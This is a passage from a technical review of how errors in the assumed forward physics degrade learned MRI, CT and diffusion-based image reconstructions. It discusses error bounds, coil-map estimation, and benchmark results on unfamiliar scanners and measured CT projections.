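Turning down the whole data term is a crude remedy because it also discards good information from the patterns that the mismatch hardly affects. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, compared remedies on motion-blurred face photographs, using a sampler that assumed an average blur instead of the true one. The best uniform reduction they tried gave a PSNR of 23.37 decibels, compared with 26.64 when they reduced the weight only along directions that an error in the blur could explain.

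### The error in three families of method

If e is the current error in the image and the learned step D multiplies small errors by a matrix J, the error after one more iteration is roughly

J(I − ηAᵀA)e + ηJAᵀEx

plus noise and whatever mistakes D makes by itself. Every iteration adds a new contribution from Ex. If each iteration also shrinks the existing error by half, the total never exceeds twice a single contribution. If the iterations don't shrink it at all, eight of them can add up to eight contributions.

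Nothing in the design of an unrolled network forces errors to shrink. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Model Mismatch using Untrained Neural Networks*, Guan, Iqbal and colleagues (2024) trained one to remove blur, then slightly altered the blur in its forward model. The PSNR between the true and altered blur kernels was 40.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of just under 1 percent of the peak. The image still deteriorated over the network's eight iterations, which Guan and colleagues attribute to accumulating error in the forward model. The experiment shows that a small error can build up in deblurring, but not how fast it would build up in MRI or CT.

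The effect on an unrolled network also depends on how the developers trained it. If they simulated the training data with A, D was never trained on the traces that Ex leaves. If they used real data from a scanner with the same E, D can learn to remove some of those traces. Guan and colleagues point out that D must then both describe plausible images and compensate for the wrong physics. The compensation fits only that E, so it may become harmful after a repair or recalibration changes E.

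A network given correct data and the correct forward model A can still produce a worse image if it was trained with a different model. Gossard and Weiss (2023) call this a training mismatch in *Training Adaptive Reconstruction Networks for Blind Inverse Problems*, and their examples from MRI, CT and deblurring show that it alone can cause a significant loss of quality. They distinguish it from a model mismatch, in which the forward model does not match the data, and whose possible results they describe as "catastrophic".

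Plug-and-play methods avoid the training mismatch because their denoiser is trained without A. However, they usually run until the image stops changing, so a wrong A has its full effect. The denoiser is also trained to remove random noise, but AᵀEx is more like a faint, displaced copy of the anatomy, so the denoiser is likely to leave much of it in place.

Diffusion samplers differ in how they use the measured data. Buttmann and Lehrmann describe DDRM, which handles each pattern of A separately. It divides each measured pattern by s, which turns noise of size σ into noise of size σ/s. At each step, it moves towards the measured value if the remaining diffusion noise is larger than σ/s, and otherwise relies mainly on the denoiser. The prior alone determines the null-space patterns. If the user sets σ to zero, the result agrees exactly with the data under the assumed A, and the whole error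 Ex/s enters every measured pattern. A larger σ gives some protection against this error, but it treats the mismatch as if it were random.

A sampler called DPS instead follows the gradient of the residual, as in the data-consistency step above. Buttmann and Lehrmann ran both samplers with the same prior and the same wrong lung conductivity on 720 simulated hearts with disease. On average, DPS placed the origin of the heartbeat 12.2 mm from its true location, and DDRM placed it 2.7 mm away. DPS may be less accurate with the right physics too, so the gap cannot be attributed to mismatch alone. But it does show that results for one diffusion sampler are a poor guide to results for another, even when both use the same prior and forward model.

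### From artefact to anatomy

Radiologists can often recognise the errors of older methods. A ghost in an accelerated MRI scan lies at a predictable distance from the anatomy it copies, and a misaligned CT scanner produces streaks or doubled edges. A learned prior can remove these signs of error.

In the two-coil example, suppose that the right pixel is empty in 95 percent of the training images and contains a small lesion of brightness 10 in the other 5 percent, while the left pixel can have any value. The readings are 100 and 55 as before, with noise of size 1. The least-squares estimate of the right pixel is 6.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. That is 4.5 standard deviations from an empty pixel and 2.2 from a lesion. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a lesion is 99 percent.

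A method with this prior would return an image of about (94, 10). It would replace the value of 6.7, which matched neither healthy tissue nor a lesion, with one typical of a lesion. Under the assumed physics, this false lesion fits the data much better than the true image does. It leaves residuals of 1 and −2, which noise of this size produces fairly often. The true image would leave a residual of 5 in coil 2, which noise would almost never produce.

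With noise of size 5, the probability of a lesion falls to 7 percent, so the method would probably leave the pixel empty. The same wrong coil map is therefore more dangerous in the scan with less noise.

More generally, a false structure h can appear when Ex is close to Ah and the prior treats h as plausible. On real scanners, Ex can fairly easily be close to Ah when the error in A is a small shift or stretch, because moving the anatomy slightly changes the data in nearly the same way. The CT phantom described earlier, whose holes moved, fits this pattern.

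Buttmann and Lehrmann give an example from a simulated heart with left bundle branch block, a fault that delays activation of the left side. At one instant, a sharp front should separate activated from resting muscle. A hand-written smoothness prior blurred the front but kept its characteristic displacement. DPS put the front in the wrong place and reduced its contrast. A reader can see that a blurred front is uncertain, but could take a misplaced one as a sign of a different fault. This is a single case, and the wrong lung conductivity may not be the only cause of these errors.

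Diffusion samplers can hallucinate even when the assumed physics is correct. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) reports hallucinations from samplers that had a linear forward model and the exact prior. An approximation inside the samplers caused the hallucinations by overestimating the uncertainty when the prior had several separate peaks. A plausible but false structure in an image is therefore not enough to show that the forward model is wrong.

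### A bound on the change in the sampled images

Renaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Posterior Sampling under Mismatched Measurement and Prior Models*, proved that a small physics mismatch has a limited effect on one plug-and-play method. Their algorithm, PnP-ULA, produces many possible images instead of one. At each step it moves a little towards the data and towards the denoiser's output, then adds random noise. Suppose it runs on the same data with the same denoiser, once with operator A₁ and once with A₂. If π₁ and π₂ are the resulting distributions of images, then

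‖π₁ − π₂‖ ≤ C‖A₁ − A₂‖ + Bδ^(1/4)

where δ is the step size. The left side is the total variation distance, which under their definition runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap.

The proof makes four main assumptions. The images in the prior must have a finite average squared size. The denoiser can magnify the difference between two images by at most a fixed factor. The data-fit term must be smooth, as it is when A is linear and the noise is Gaussian. Finally, δ must be small enough, and the algorithm includes a term that pulls images back if they leave a bounded region.

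Renaud and colleagues conclude that errors do not accumulate in this algorithm. The deterioration that Guan and colleagues saw does not contradict this, because an unrolled network does not have to meet the conditions that the conclusion depends on.

The bound has limited practical use because C and B have no numerical values, and C grows with the size of the data. One line of the proof also drops a factor of 1/σ², and restoring it makes the bound looser as the noise falls. The two-coil example suggests that some dependence on the noise is unavoidable. In that example ‖E‖ is 0.05, and with a nearly flat prior the distance rises from about 0.8 to 1.98 as the noise falls from 5 to 1. At the lower noise level, the right and wrong physics give distributions with almost no overlap, despite the small error in A.

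Renaud and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur of width 3 to two face images, then assumed widths from 0 to just under 3. The distance between the distributions fell roughly linearly as the assumed width approached the true one. They did not test widths above 3, although overestimating a blur tends to cause ringing at edges. The theorem compares two sets of reconstructions, and both can be far from the patient's actual anatomy.

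### A bound that assumes the operator is right

*Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds* (Maier, Syben and colleagues, 2019) proves a result that people often cite in favour of building physics into networks. It treats the ideal reconstruction as a chain of functions and the network as a chain of approximations to them. Each true function must be continuous on a bounded domain and have a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much it can magnify a difference between two inputs. The network's total error is then at most the sum of the layers' errors, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of everything that follows that layer. A known layer has no error, so it adds nothing to this sum.

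The 2026 version by Maier and colleagues bounds the average squared error instead:

average squared error ≤ Σ g_l × (average squared error of layer l)

The factor g_l depends on the Lipschitz constants of the later layers. For a learned layer, they assume that the layer's average squared error is at most

C²/n + κ p log(N)/N

where n is the layer's width, p its number of parameters and N the number of training samples, while C and κ are constants. A known layer again contributes zero, but by "known" they mean exactly equal to the true function.

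If a fixed layer is wrong, the first inequality still holds, but it again includes an error term for that layer. The proof doesn't require any layer to be exact, only that each layer's output stays within the range where the next true function's Lipschitz constant applies. In the filtered-backprojection network from the first section, only the step that sets negative pixels to zero follows the backprojection, and the factor g for the backprojection is 4. A wrong scanner geometry can therefore add at most four times the average squared error of the backprojection.

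Fixing a layer removes the error of learning it but adds the error of the wrong physics, so it tightens the bound only if the second error is smaller. As the number of training samples N grows from 100 to 10,000, the log(N)/N term in the learning error falls by a factor of 50, while the error of the fixed layer stays the same. An approximate operator can therefore be a good choice for a small dataset but a poor one for a large dataset.

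The repaired bound is still only an upper limit, because layers trained with a wrong operator may partly compensate for the operator's error and make the real error smaller. If the scanner changes after training, the true functions change too, and the learned layers may become wrong along with the fixed one. Calculating the extra term also requires knowing E. The 2019 paper acknowledges that simplified physical models introduce slight errors, but its theorems do not include them. Mukherjee and colleagues state in their survey that a method can guarantee recovery of the true image only if it takes the model mismatch into account.

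### How the instability results differ

According to Gossard and Weiss, Antun and colleagues showed that carefully chosen noise, or a change to the forward operator, can cause "disastrous hallucinations" in some networks. The operator change is close to the physics mismatch discussed here, but the chosen noise is an adversarial perturbation that leaves A correct.

An attack and a physics mismatch both add a disturbance to the network's input, Ax. For the mismatch, that disturbance is Ex. A guarantee that covered every disturbance up to the size of Ex would therefore also limit the effect of the mismatch. A test with smaller disturbances would not establish that limit, and Ex is often large. In the two-coil example, it is more than 4 percent of the data.

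A method that fails an attack test may still work on a real scanner, because the attacker searches for the most damaging disturbance, while Ex can only take the forms that a scanner fault and a patient produce together. However, a wrong coil map affects every scan until someone corrects it, whereas attacks are rare. Gossard and Weiss cite later experiments in which careful training made networks about as stable as hand-written methods.

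Gottschling and colleagues' result concerns the null space. Suppose two plausible images differ by a lesion that changes the data by only 0.01. A method that reconstructs both correctly is unstable, because it has to add or remove a whole lesion when the data change by 0.01. A method that ignores such small changes is stable but gets one of the two images wrong. Guan and colleagues cite this work on the trade-off between accuracy and stability.

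That trade-off exists even if A is perfect, so better calibration would not remove it. Physics mismatch makes it worse, since an Ex of 0.01 in the right direction can add or remove the lesion without any attacker. Mismatch can also cause errors when the reconstruction is stable. In the two-coil example, least squares never more than doubles a disturbance, but the mismatch still produces a ghost in the empty pixel.

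## How much do MRI reconstructions suffer on unfamiliar scanners?

On real data, the loss can be several decibels. In *UEPS*, Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained reconstruction networks on Siemens brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection of raw k-space data, and tested them without retraining on ten unfamiliar datasets. All the scans were fourfold undersampled. E2EVarNet, a standard unrolled network, scored 41.93 decibels on new fastMRI brain scans but averaged 35.33 on the unfamiliar sets, about 4.6 times the squared error. A version without coil sensitivity maps scored 41.90 decibels on the familiar scans and averaged a higher 37.54 on the unfamiliar ones.

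Zhou and colleagues conclude that coil maps are the main obstacle to using these networks on new scanners. However, anatomy, contrast, manufacturer and coils all changed together in most of the test sets, so determining how much of the loss comes from wrong physics takes some work.

### A network without coil maps

E2EVarNet uses a separate network to estimate the coil maps, so part of its forward model is learned. On an unfamiliar scanner, the Fourier transform and the list of measured k-space points are still correct, but the estimated maps may be wrong, so a distribution shift can cause a physics mismatch.

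Zhou and colleagues tested the maps separately. They used the maps to combine fully sampled coil images into one image, then compared it with the root sum of squares of the coil images, which perfect maps would reproduce. As a baseline, they used maps from BART, a conventional toolbox that needs no training. On familiar brain scans, the learned maps scored 44.28 decibels and BART's scored 44.95. On unfamiliar data, the learned maps fell to 38.16 and BART's to 41.71. The unfamiliar data were harder for both methods, but the learned maps' deficit grew from 0.67 to 3.55 decibels.

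In a standard unrolled network, each iteration uses the maps to merge the coil images, cleans up the merged image, and then uses the maps again to split it into coil images for data consistency. A wrong map therefore causes errors twice per iteration, through the same leakage between pixels that produced the ghost in the two-coil example. The redesigned network, called UE for "unrolled expanded", cleans up each coil image separately. Its data-consistency step needs only the Fourier transform and the sampling pattern. The network merges the coil images once, at the end, by root sum of squares.

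UE no longer uses a useful piece of physics, the differences between coils, to separate overlapping pixels, so it relies more on the learned prior. On familiar scans, the resulting loss was only 0.03 decibels.

It also needs much more computation, because the denoiser runs once for every coil. With a transformer as the denoiser, the runtime rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of coils, from 16.5 units with four coils to 60.8 with 15 and 132.6 with 32. The full UEPS design cut the average runtime by 61 percent through two changes. Its early iterations work on a 64 × 64 image from the centre of k-space, and later ones add measured points from further out. In the last two of its four iterations, most of the transformer layers also concentrate on the one direction in which undersampling makes pixels overlap. UEPS averaged 37.75 decibels on the unfamiliar sets.

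### What the comparison isolates

The other methods that Zhou and colleagues tested help explain the fall. AeSPa and SCAMPI, in the table below, are untrained methods, which fit a network to each scan separately and need no training set.

| Method | fastMRI brain (dB) | Average of ten unfamiliar sets (dB) | Fall (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2EVarNet | 41.93 | 35.33 | 6.60 |
| UE | 41.90 | 37.54 | 4.36 |
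| Vision transformer | 41.42 | 35.27 | 6.15 |
| U-Net | 40.58 | 32.91 | 7.67 |
| AeSPa | 35.68 | 32.35 | 3.33 |
| SCAMPI | 36.48 | 33.69 | 2.79 |

The vision transformer and the U-Net are not unrolled, so they have no repeated data-consistency steps through which a wrong map could spread, yet their scores fell by about as much as E2EVarNet's or more. The untrained methods also lost about 3 decibels, even though they had no training scans for the test sets to differ from. Some of the test sets are probably just harder, perhaps because they are noisier. A network trained on each new set would show how well any method could do there, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one.

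Results also differ between individual sets. On a set from a 0.3-tesla scanner with four coils, the learned maps scored 44.40 decibels, slightly better than on the familiar brain scans. E2EVarNet's reconstructions still fell to 35.62 decibels, so bad maps can hardly explain most of that fall. On one 7-tesla set, the learned maps were 6.71 decibels worse than BART's, and UEPS beat E2EVarNet by 3.53 decibels, its largest margin on any set.

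Across the ten sets, UEPS's lead tended to be larger where the learned maps were further behind BART's, with a correlation of about 0.68. This supports the coil-map explanation, but the sets are not independent, because they come from only five collections. Five sets are different echoes from the same 20 people on a 7-tesla Philips scanner, and two are different views of the same 67 brains.

Most of those collections differ from the training data in several ways. The 7-tesla scans had a different manufacturer, field strength, coil and pulse sequence. The fastMRI knee scans had the same manufacturer, field strengths and type of sequence as the training data, but differed in coil and anatomy. E2EVarNet scored 38.40 decibels on the knee scans, and the vision transformer scored 39.89.

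Removing the maps also changes other parts of the model. UE's denoiser works on single-coil images, which look different from merged ones, and the final merge may average out some of the denoiser's mistakes. A more direct test would give E2EVarNet the BART maps on the unfamiliar scans and change nothing else. Zhou and colleagues do not report that test, so UE's 2.21-decibel gain on unfamiliar data measures the effect of the whole redesign.

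### Earlier tests that changed one thing at a time

Some older experiments were smaller but better controlled. Knoll, Hammernik and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the generalization of learned image reconstruction*, trained an unrolled network on knee scans from one 3-tesla Siemens scanner. The scans were taken with and without fat suppression, which affects both contrast and noise. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 20 with it and 80 without. To separate the two effects, the team made a third set by adding noise to the scans without fat suppression until the ratios matched.

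On an example fat-suppressed slice, a network trained on the same type of scan reached an SSIM of 0.89. Training on clear scans instead lowered this to 0.81 and left a lot of noise in the image. Adding noise to the clear training scans raised SSIM to 0.88, even though their contrast still differed from that of the fat-suppressed slice, so the difference in noise accounted for nearly all of the loss. In the other direction, a network trained on fat-suppressed scans slightly blurred a clear slice, and SSIM fell from 0.94 to 0.91. Results across all the test patients agreed with these examples.

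Knoll and colleagues computed the coil maps for every scan with ESPIRiT, a conventional method that uses the centre of k-space. The maps therefore did not depend on the training data, and the losses came from what the network had learned about noise. *SNRAware* (2025) found something similar for networks that remove noise from MRI images. In a phantom test, networks trained without information about how the reconstruction had changed the noise performed worst.

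The sampling pattern made less difference. When Knoll and colleagues trained on regular undersampling and tested on random undersampling, SSIM fell from 0.96 to 0.95. Training on random and testing on regular undersampling left SSIM the same but produced faint residual artefacts. Training on both patterns worked about as well as training on the one used in testing. In *Learning Deep MRI Reconstruction Models from Scratch in Low-Data Regimes* (2023), one network lost 0.4 decibels when only the sampling pattern changed. The software is told which k-space points the scanner measured, so in these examples the forward model is correct and the mismatch is in the training.

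A change in acceleration can cause a larger drop in image quality. In *Pruning Unrolled Networks (PUN) at Initialization for MRI Reconstruction Improves Generalization*, Liang, Bell and colleagues (2024) trained an unrolled network called MoDL on fourfold undersampled knee scans, using coil sensitivity maps from BART. It scored 34.2 decibels at fourfold undersampling and 31.75 at eightfold. Any method would do worse with half the data, so only part of this loss comes from training at fourfold. But the result shows that a drop of more than 2 decibels can occur without any error in the assumed physics. A pruned version with 3 percent of the weights scored higher at both levels, with 34.69 and 32.72 decibels.

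Johnson, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the robustness of learned MR image reconstruction to systematic deviations*, asked the finalists of the 2019 fastMRI challenge to run their networks on altered knee scans without retraining. In one test, the researchers mathematically combined the 15 coil channels into 10 and then into 5. Most of the networks produced very similar images with 15, 10 and 5 channels. The exception was a network that took each coil as a separate input channel and had no sensitivity maps. UE also has no sensitivity maps, but it can accept any number of coils because it applies the same denoiser to each one.

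That test is easier than a new coil, because the combined channels still come from the coil used in training. In their 2024 review, *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues report that many of these networks were sensitive to distribution shifts, including changes in the number of coils. Johnson and colleagues found the opposite for coils.

The networks coped less well with noise and unfamiliar structures. Added noise led to over-smoothed images. Johnson and colleagues say this noise reduced the signal-to-noise ratio to two thirds and one half of its original value, but independent noise adds in quadrature, so the amounts they give would reduce it only to about 0.89 and 0.71. The networks may therefore be more sensitive to noise than the paper suggests. Fine grids that the researchers drew into the images almost disappeared at eightfold undersampling.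 In one patient, a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, became much clearer with a different random sampling pattern at the same acceleration. Most of these results are visual comparisons, so they do not give an average loss.

Training may not explain all of this loss. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) found that trained and untrained methods "suffer very similarly from distribution shifts" when both are tuned for a particular dataset. An untrained method still has settings tuned on familiar scans. Some of the 3 decibels that AeSPa and SCAMPI lost may therefore come from their settings, and the rest from harder data.

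### Other manufacturers and other coils

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) reports a test across manufacturers. Teams could train only on brain scans from Siemens machines, and their models were then tested on 211 scans from GE machines and 118 from Philips machines. The winning team, AIRS Medical, had an average SSIM of 0.964 on Siemens scans and 0.940 on the others. Its score rose from 0.965 to 0.975 on T2 images but fell from 0.967 to 0.902 on T1 images taken without a contrast agent.

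Part of the difficulty came from how GE scanners save their data. Scanners from all three manufacturers collect extra samples along each k-space line, but the GE scanners discarded them before writing the file. Muckley and colleagues observed that the missing samples can reduce SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if a team makes no other adjustment, far more than the winner's average loss. They also say that the GE scanner did not work very differently from the others. A team that saw only the scores could easily have mistaken this difference in file format for one in scanner physics. The GE scans also used a different version of FLAIR, a sequence that suppresses signal from fluid, so contrast also differed.

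Six radiologists rated artefacts in selected images from the top three teams, on a scale where 1 was best and a 3 would affect diagnosis. AIRS Medical averaged 1.42, but the third-placed team, ResoNNance, averaged 3.08, although its SSIM was only 0.027 lower. One ResoNNance image contained a false groove or blood vessel in the brain. Several radiologists said none of the images from the unfamiliar scanners would be acceptable.

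The top two teams on GE and Philips scans both calculated their coil maps with ESPIRiT. On Siemens scans, two of the top three used learned maps. This fits the explanation Zhou and colleagues later gave, but the evidence is weak because the networks differed in many other ways. One team with learned maps would have reached the top three on the unfamiliar scanners if the score had ignored the image background.

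*Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction Challenge* (Beauferris, Teuwen and colleagues, 2022) came closer to changing only the coil. All the scans were T1-weighted brain images of presumed healthy people from one model of 3-tesla GE scanner. Teams trained networks on scans from a 12-channel coil, and the organisers tested the networks on 50 scans from that coil and 50 from a 32-channel coil, at fivefold undersampling.

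A higher PSNR with an unfamiliar coil does not rule out damage to the images. The best PSNR rose from 35.7 decibels with the familiar 12-channel coil to 38.3 with the unfamiliar 32-channel coil. This was probably because the data were better, since even a plain reconstruction with zeros in place of the missing points gained 1.2 decibels. But when an experienced observer compared images from the best two networks with the fully sampled references, the anatomy deviated in 14 of 50 images from the 32-channel coil and only 2 of 50 from the 12-channel coil.

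Beauferris and colleagues also saw artefacts in networks that estimated coil maps, but not in networks that took all the coils as input without maps. The networks without maps could not run on the 32-channel data, so the comparison does not show how they would have handled an unfamiliar coil. The study had only one observer and used different volunteers for each coil. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that changing the coil alone can alter the anatomy in a learned reconstruction.

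### Gradient errors on an MRI-Linac

Luo and colleagues imaged a phantom on an MRI-Linac and found some markers up to 25 mm out of place before gradient correction. In these measurements, the effect of another term in the forward model is easier to separate from that of unfamiliar anatomy. Anatomy cannot explain the displacement, because it also appears in a plain Fourier reconstruction of fully sampled data, which has no learned component.

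It is harder to tell how much the correction helped the network in the same study. Luo and colleagues trained their network, ReCoFlow-MRI, on 8,351 fastMRI brain images, using k-space data that they simulated with the scanner's measured gradient errors. For each scan, the software makes a corrected image from the undersampled data, and the network uses it as a guide to turn random noise into the final image in five steps. On simulated test scans at eightfold undersampling, the network scored 34.85 decibels, compared with 32.63 for the best competing method.

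All the learned methods in that comparison received the gradient correction, so the difference of 2.22 decibels comes from the network design and training. In another test, removing the guiding image lowered the score from 34.42 to 26.96 decibels, but that image contains the patient's anatomy as well as the correction. To isolate the effect of the correction, Luo and colleagues would need to train and run the network with a guiding image made from the uncorrected Fourier model.

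They also tested the network on real MRI-Linac scans of two phantoms and one volunteer. They collected full k-space data and deleted points afterwards. This retrospective test can miss problems that would occur in an actual faster scan. The reference images also used a gradient correction, so an error in the measured gradient field could affect both the reference and the reconstruction. For the grid phantom, they retrained the networks on 282 images of it before testing them on 20 others. They did not retrain for the brain phantom or the volunteer, so those results are better evidence of how the network handles new objects. However, the network had already trained with this scanner's gradient errors, so the scanner's physics was familiar to it.

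The earlier phantom experiments on gradient delays also isolated one physical term, the k-space trajectory. They used no learned prior, so they show the damage to a conventional image but not how a trained network would change that damage.

### How much of the loss is physics?

Coil map errors may account for roughly a third of the fall in E2EVarNet's score, since removing the maps reduced the fall from 6.60 to 4.36 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, and when the same scores are converted to squared error, they suggest that the redesign, UE, removed about half of the increase. Map errors could account for less than either figure if UE's other changes also helped. They could also account for more, because correct maps would let the network use the differences between coils, which UE gives up.

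The 4.36 decibels that UE still lost must come from harder data and from the difference between the training and test scans, because UE's forward model is exact for each coil image. Zhou and colleagues made the undersampled data by deleting points from the same k-space data that produced the reference images, and the forward model consists only of the Fourier transform and the list of remaining points.

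That reasoning applies only to errors relative to the reference image, because PSNR does not measure any distortion that the reference shares. On the MRI-Linac, a network that perfectly reproduced an uncorrected reference would get the highest possible PSNR and still put one marker 25 mm from its true position.

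## What happens when CT, ultrasound and optical methods move from simulation to real scans?

*Towards reconstructing experimental sparse-view X-ray CT data with diffusion models*, by Thomsen, Wang and colleagues, compares a diffusion method's results on simulated and measured CT projections. Switching to measured projections lowered reconstruction quality by about 1 decibel at one software setting and almost 13 at another. The experiment avoids the main problem with the MRI comparisons because only the source of the data changes, while the object and the prior stay the same. The ultrasound and optical studies are less controlled, but they include cases in which the assumed sound speed, detector positions or scattering were wrong.

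### One phantom and four sets of projections

The team built a physical version of the Shepp-Logan phantom, a standard test image made of ellipses that roughly resembles a slice through a head. They laser-cut ellipses into a 6 mm acrylic plate, left two full of air and filled the others with epoxy resin. A laboratory CT scanner in Amsterdam took 901 projections over a full turn. The team used only the central row of the detector, which made the problem two-dimensional.

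The team trained three diffusion priors, each on 10,000 artificial images of ellipses with random variations. The standard prior was trained on variations of the textbook phantom, the experimental prior on variations of the laser-cut design, and the mixed prior on larger variations of both. They then tested the priors on four sets of projections.

| Test set | Source of the projections | Reference image |
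|---|---|---|
| Standard simulation | Computed from the textbook phantom | Textbook phantom |
| Design simulation | Computed from the laser-cut design | Laser-cut design |
| Reconstruction simulation | Computed from a full-view CT image of the real phantom | That CT image |
| Measurement | Recorded by the scanner | The same CT image |

In the three simulations the physics is exact, so a poor result comes from the prior or from a harder object. The reconstruction simulation and the measurement share a reference image and differ only in their projections, so Thomsen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to the forward model. But measured projections also contain photon noise, which may explain some of the gap.

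A wrong prior could ruin the image even when the physics was exact. This happened with the standard prior on the laser-cut phantom and with the experimental prior on the textbook phantom. The mixed prior worked on all four test sets. On the design simulation, it beat the prior made for that phantom by about 5 decibels when there were more than five projections. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that the high-contrast textbook phantoms helped it learn sharper edges. The mixed prior's advantage largely disappeared on the last two test sets, where both priors scored lower with measured projections than with simulated ones.

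### How much weight to give the data

The team used a diffusion method called DDS, short for decomposed diffusion sampling. At each step, the denoiser proposes a clean image p, and DDS then looks for the image x that minimises

½γ‖y − Ax‖² + ½‖x − p‖²

where γ is the data weight. For a pattern that reaches the data with strength s, the exact solution gives the measured value a share of γs²/(1 + γs²) and the denoiser's value the rest. If s is 1, the measured value gets 33 percent when γ is 0.5 and 83 percent when γ is 5.

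The scores below are PSNRs in decibels for 24 views and images of 256 × 256 pixels.

| Data weight γ | Simulated, 1,000 steps | Measured, 1,000 steps | Measured, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 25.94 | 24.91 | 23.68 |
| Constant 5 | 26.82 | 14.07 | 24.43 |
| Falling from 5 to 0 | 24.14 | 24.09 | 24.45 |
| Falling from 50 to 0 | 25.51 | 25.23 | 24.54 |
| Falling from 150 to 0 | 26.29 | 25.69 | 24.56 |

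A constant weight of 5 was the best choice on simulated data and by far the worst on measured data. Its score of 14.07 decibels on measured data corresponds to a typical error of about 20 percent of peak brightness, compared with under 5 percent for the simulated projections. Much of that error was a drift in overall image brightness. Structure was better preserved, with SSIM falling from 0.838 to 0.728.

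This collapse is a poor measure of how wrong the physics was, because the same weight and measured data gave 24.43 decibels when the method took 100 steps instead of 1,000. Thomsen and colleagues attribute the collapse to both unmodelled physics and the sampler's approximations, whose errors build up over many steps. With a constant weight of 0.5, switching to measured data lowered the result by only 1.03 decibels, which is probably closer to the loss caused by the scanner's imperfections and noise.

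Adding views made the failure worse. At a constant weight of 5, going from 12 to 24 views raised the score on simulated data from 25.53 to 26.82 decibels but lowered it on measured data from 22.34 to 14.07 decibels. When the forward model is wrong, each extra view adds equations that the true image does not satisfy. Extra views also increase s, which gives the data a larger share at the same γ.

The remedy was to start with a high weight and reduce it steadily to zero. Early on, the image is mostly noise, which hides the mismatch, so a high weight can set the overall shape without much harm. Later, a low weight lets the prior remove streaks instead of fitting them. With a starting weight of 150, this restored the score on measured data to 25.69 decibels.

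A weight that falls from 150 stays above 5, the constant weight that failed, until about the last 33 of the 1,000 steps, and its average is 15 times as high. The build-up of errors over many steps therefore cannot fully explain the drift in brightness. The final steps, in which the prior dominates, must either prevent the drift or undo it.

The best schedule depends on the score used. On measured data, a starting weight of 150 gave the highest PSNR, but a starting weight of 5 gave a higher SSIM (0.847 compared with 0.781). Thomsen and colleagues warn that an image with streaks can still have a high PSNR, and one with clean but false shapes can have a high SSIM. After looking at the images, they preferred a starting weight of 50, but they had a reference image to help them choose, which a hospital would not have for a new patient.

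### Shifted holes and coarse pixels

The phantom's smallest details are three fine holes. In the design simulation, a brightness profile through the holes closely followed the true one, especially with the mixed prior. With measured data, the dips in the profile were consistently offset. This is the displacement of the holes mentioned earlier, which Thomsen and colleagues class as a form of hallucination.

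They do not identify the error that moved the holes, but a misplaced detector could have this effect. Suppose that at every angle the shadow of a point lands a distance δ to one side of the predicted place. With parallel rays, moving the point by d changes its predicted shadow by d·n, where n is the direction along the detector. The least-squares fit is the d that brings d·n closest to δ over all the angles. For views spread over a half turn, this gives a shift of 4δ/π, or about 1.27δ. For a full turn the shift is zero, because n reverses between opposite views and the errors cancel, leaving only a blur.

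The sparse reconstructions used views from a half turn, while the scanner recorded all its views over a full turn. A misplaced detector could therefore shift the holes in the sparse reconstructions but not in the reference. The scanner's rays actually spread out from a point, which would change the exact figures.

Pixel size also contributes to the gap between simulated and measured data, because the edges of real ellipses do not follow pixel boundaries. Most tests used 128 × 128 pixel images and a 478-channel detector, so each pixel would cover nearly four channels if the image spans the detector. When the team repeated the comparison at 256 × 256 and 512 × 512, the gap narrowed but did not close. They attribute the rest to errors such as a wrong X-ray spectrum or scanner geometry, though they did not test these separately.

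These results all come from one flat phantom. Thomsen and colleagues consider it a best case because its simple shapes let them train a closely matched prior, and they expect a wider gap for textured anatomy and 3D scans. Their reference image also came from the same scanner, so PSNR does not measure errors common to the reference and the reconstruction, such as beam hardening. The laser-cut design could provide an independent check on the hole positions, to within the cutter's accuracy.

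### Ten diffusion methods and two rocks

For the real-data part of the DM4CT benchmark, Shi and colleagues scanned two rocks of similar composition at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Apart from a small case study, the benchmark's real scans are of rocks, not patients. The team used the same settings for both rocks and took 1,200 projections of each. They trained the models on one rock, tested them on 200, 100 or 60 projections of the other, and compared the results with a reconstruction from all 1,200.

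Four of the ten diffusion methods needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory and could not run on these scans. The table gives the PSNR of four of the other six and of three baselines: SwinIR, a supervised post-processing network; SIRT, a 1972 method that repeats data-consistency steps without a learned prior; and filtered backprojection (FBP).

| Method | Type | 200 projections | 100 projections | 60 projections |
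|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinIR | Supervised network | 33.75 | 33.05 | 32.41 |
| Reddiff | Diffusion | 28.43 | 28.24 | 28.06 |
| SIRT | Iterative, no learning | 28.16 | 28.06 | 27.92 |
| DDS | Diffusion | 28.36 | 28.10 | 27.90 |
| PGDM | Diffusion | 27.60 | 26.31 | 26.22 |
| FBP | Direct formula | 27.76 | 26.35 | 24.95 |
| DPS | Diffusion | 27.52 | 16.47 | 19.50 |

On the real scans, with 60 projections, the best diffusion method, Reddiff, beat SIRT by only 0.14 decibels. On simulated patient scans with 80 noisy projections, the best diffusion method beat SIRT by 4.42 decibels. Shi and colleagues suggest that the methods did worse on the real scans because of limited training data and distribution shift. They do not attribute the drop to the forward model, and the benchmark provides no way to test whether it contributed.

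DPS failed at both 60 and 100 projections, but it scored lower at 100. Poor tuning is a more likely cause than wrong physics. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues increased the size of DPS's data-consistency step, and the image improved at first and then collapsed.

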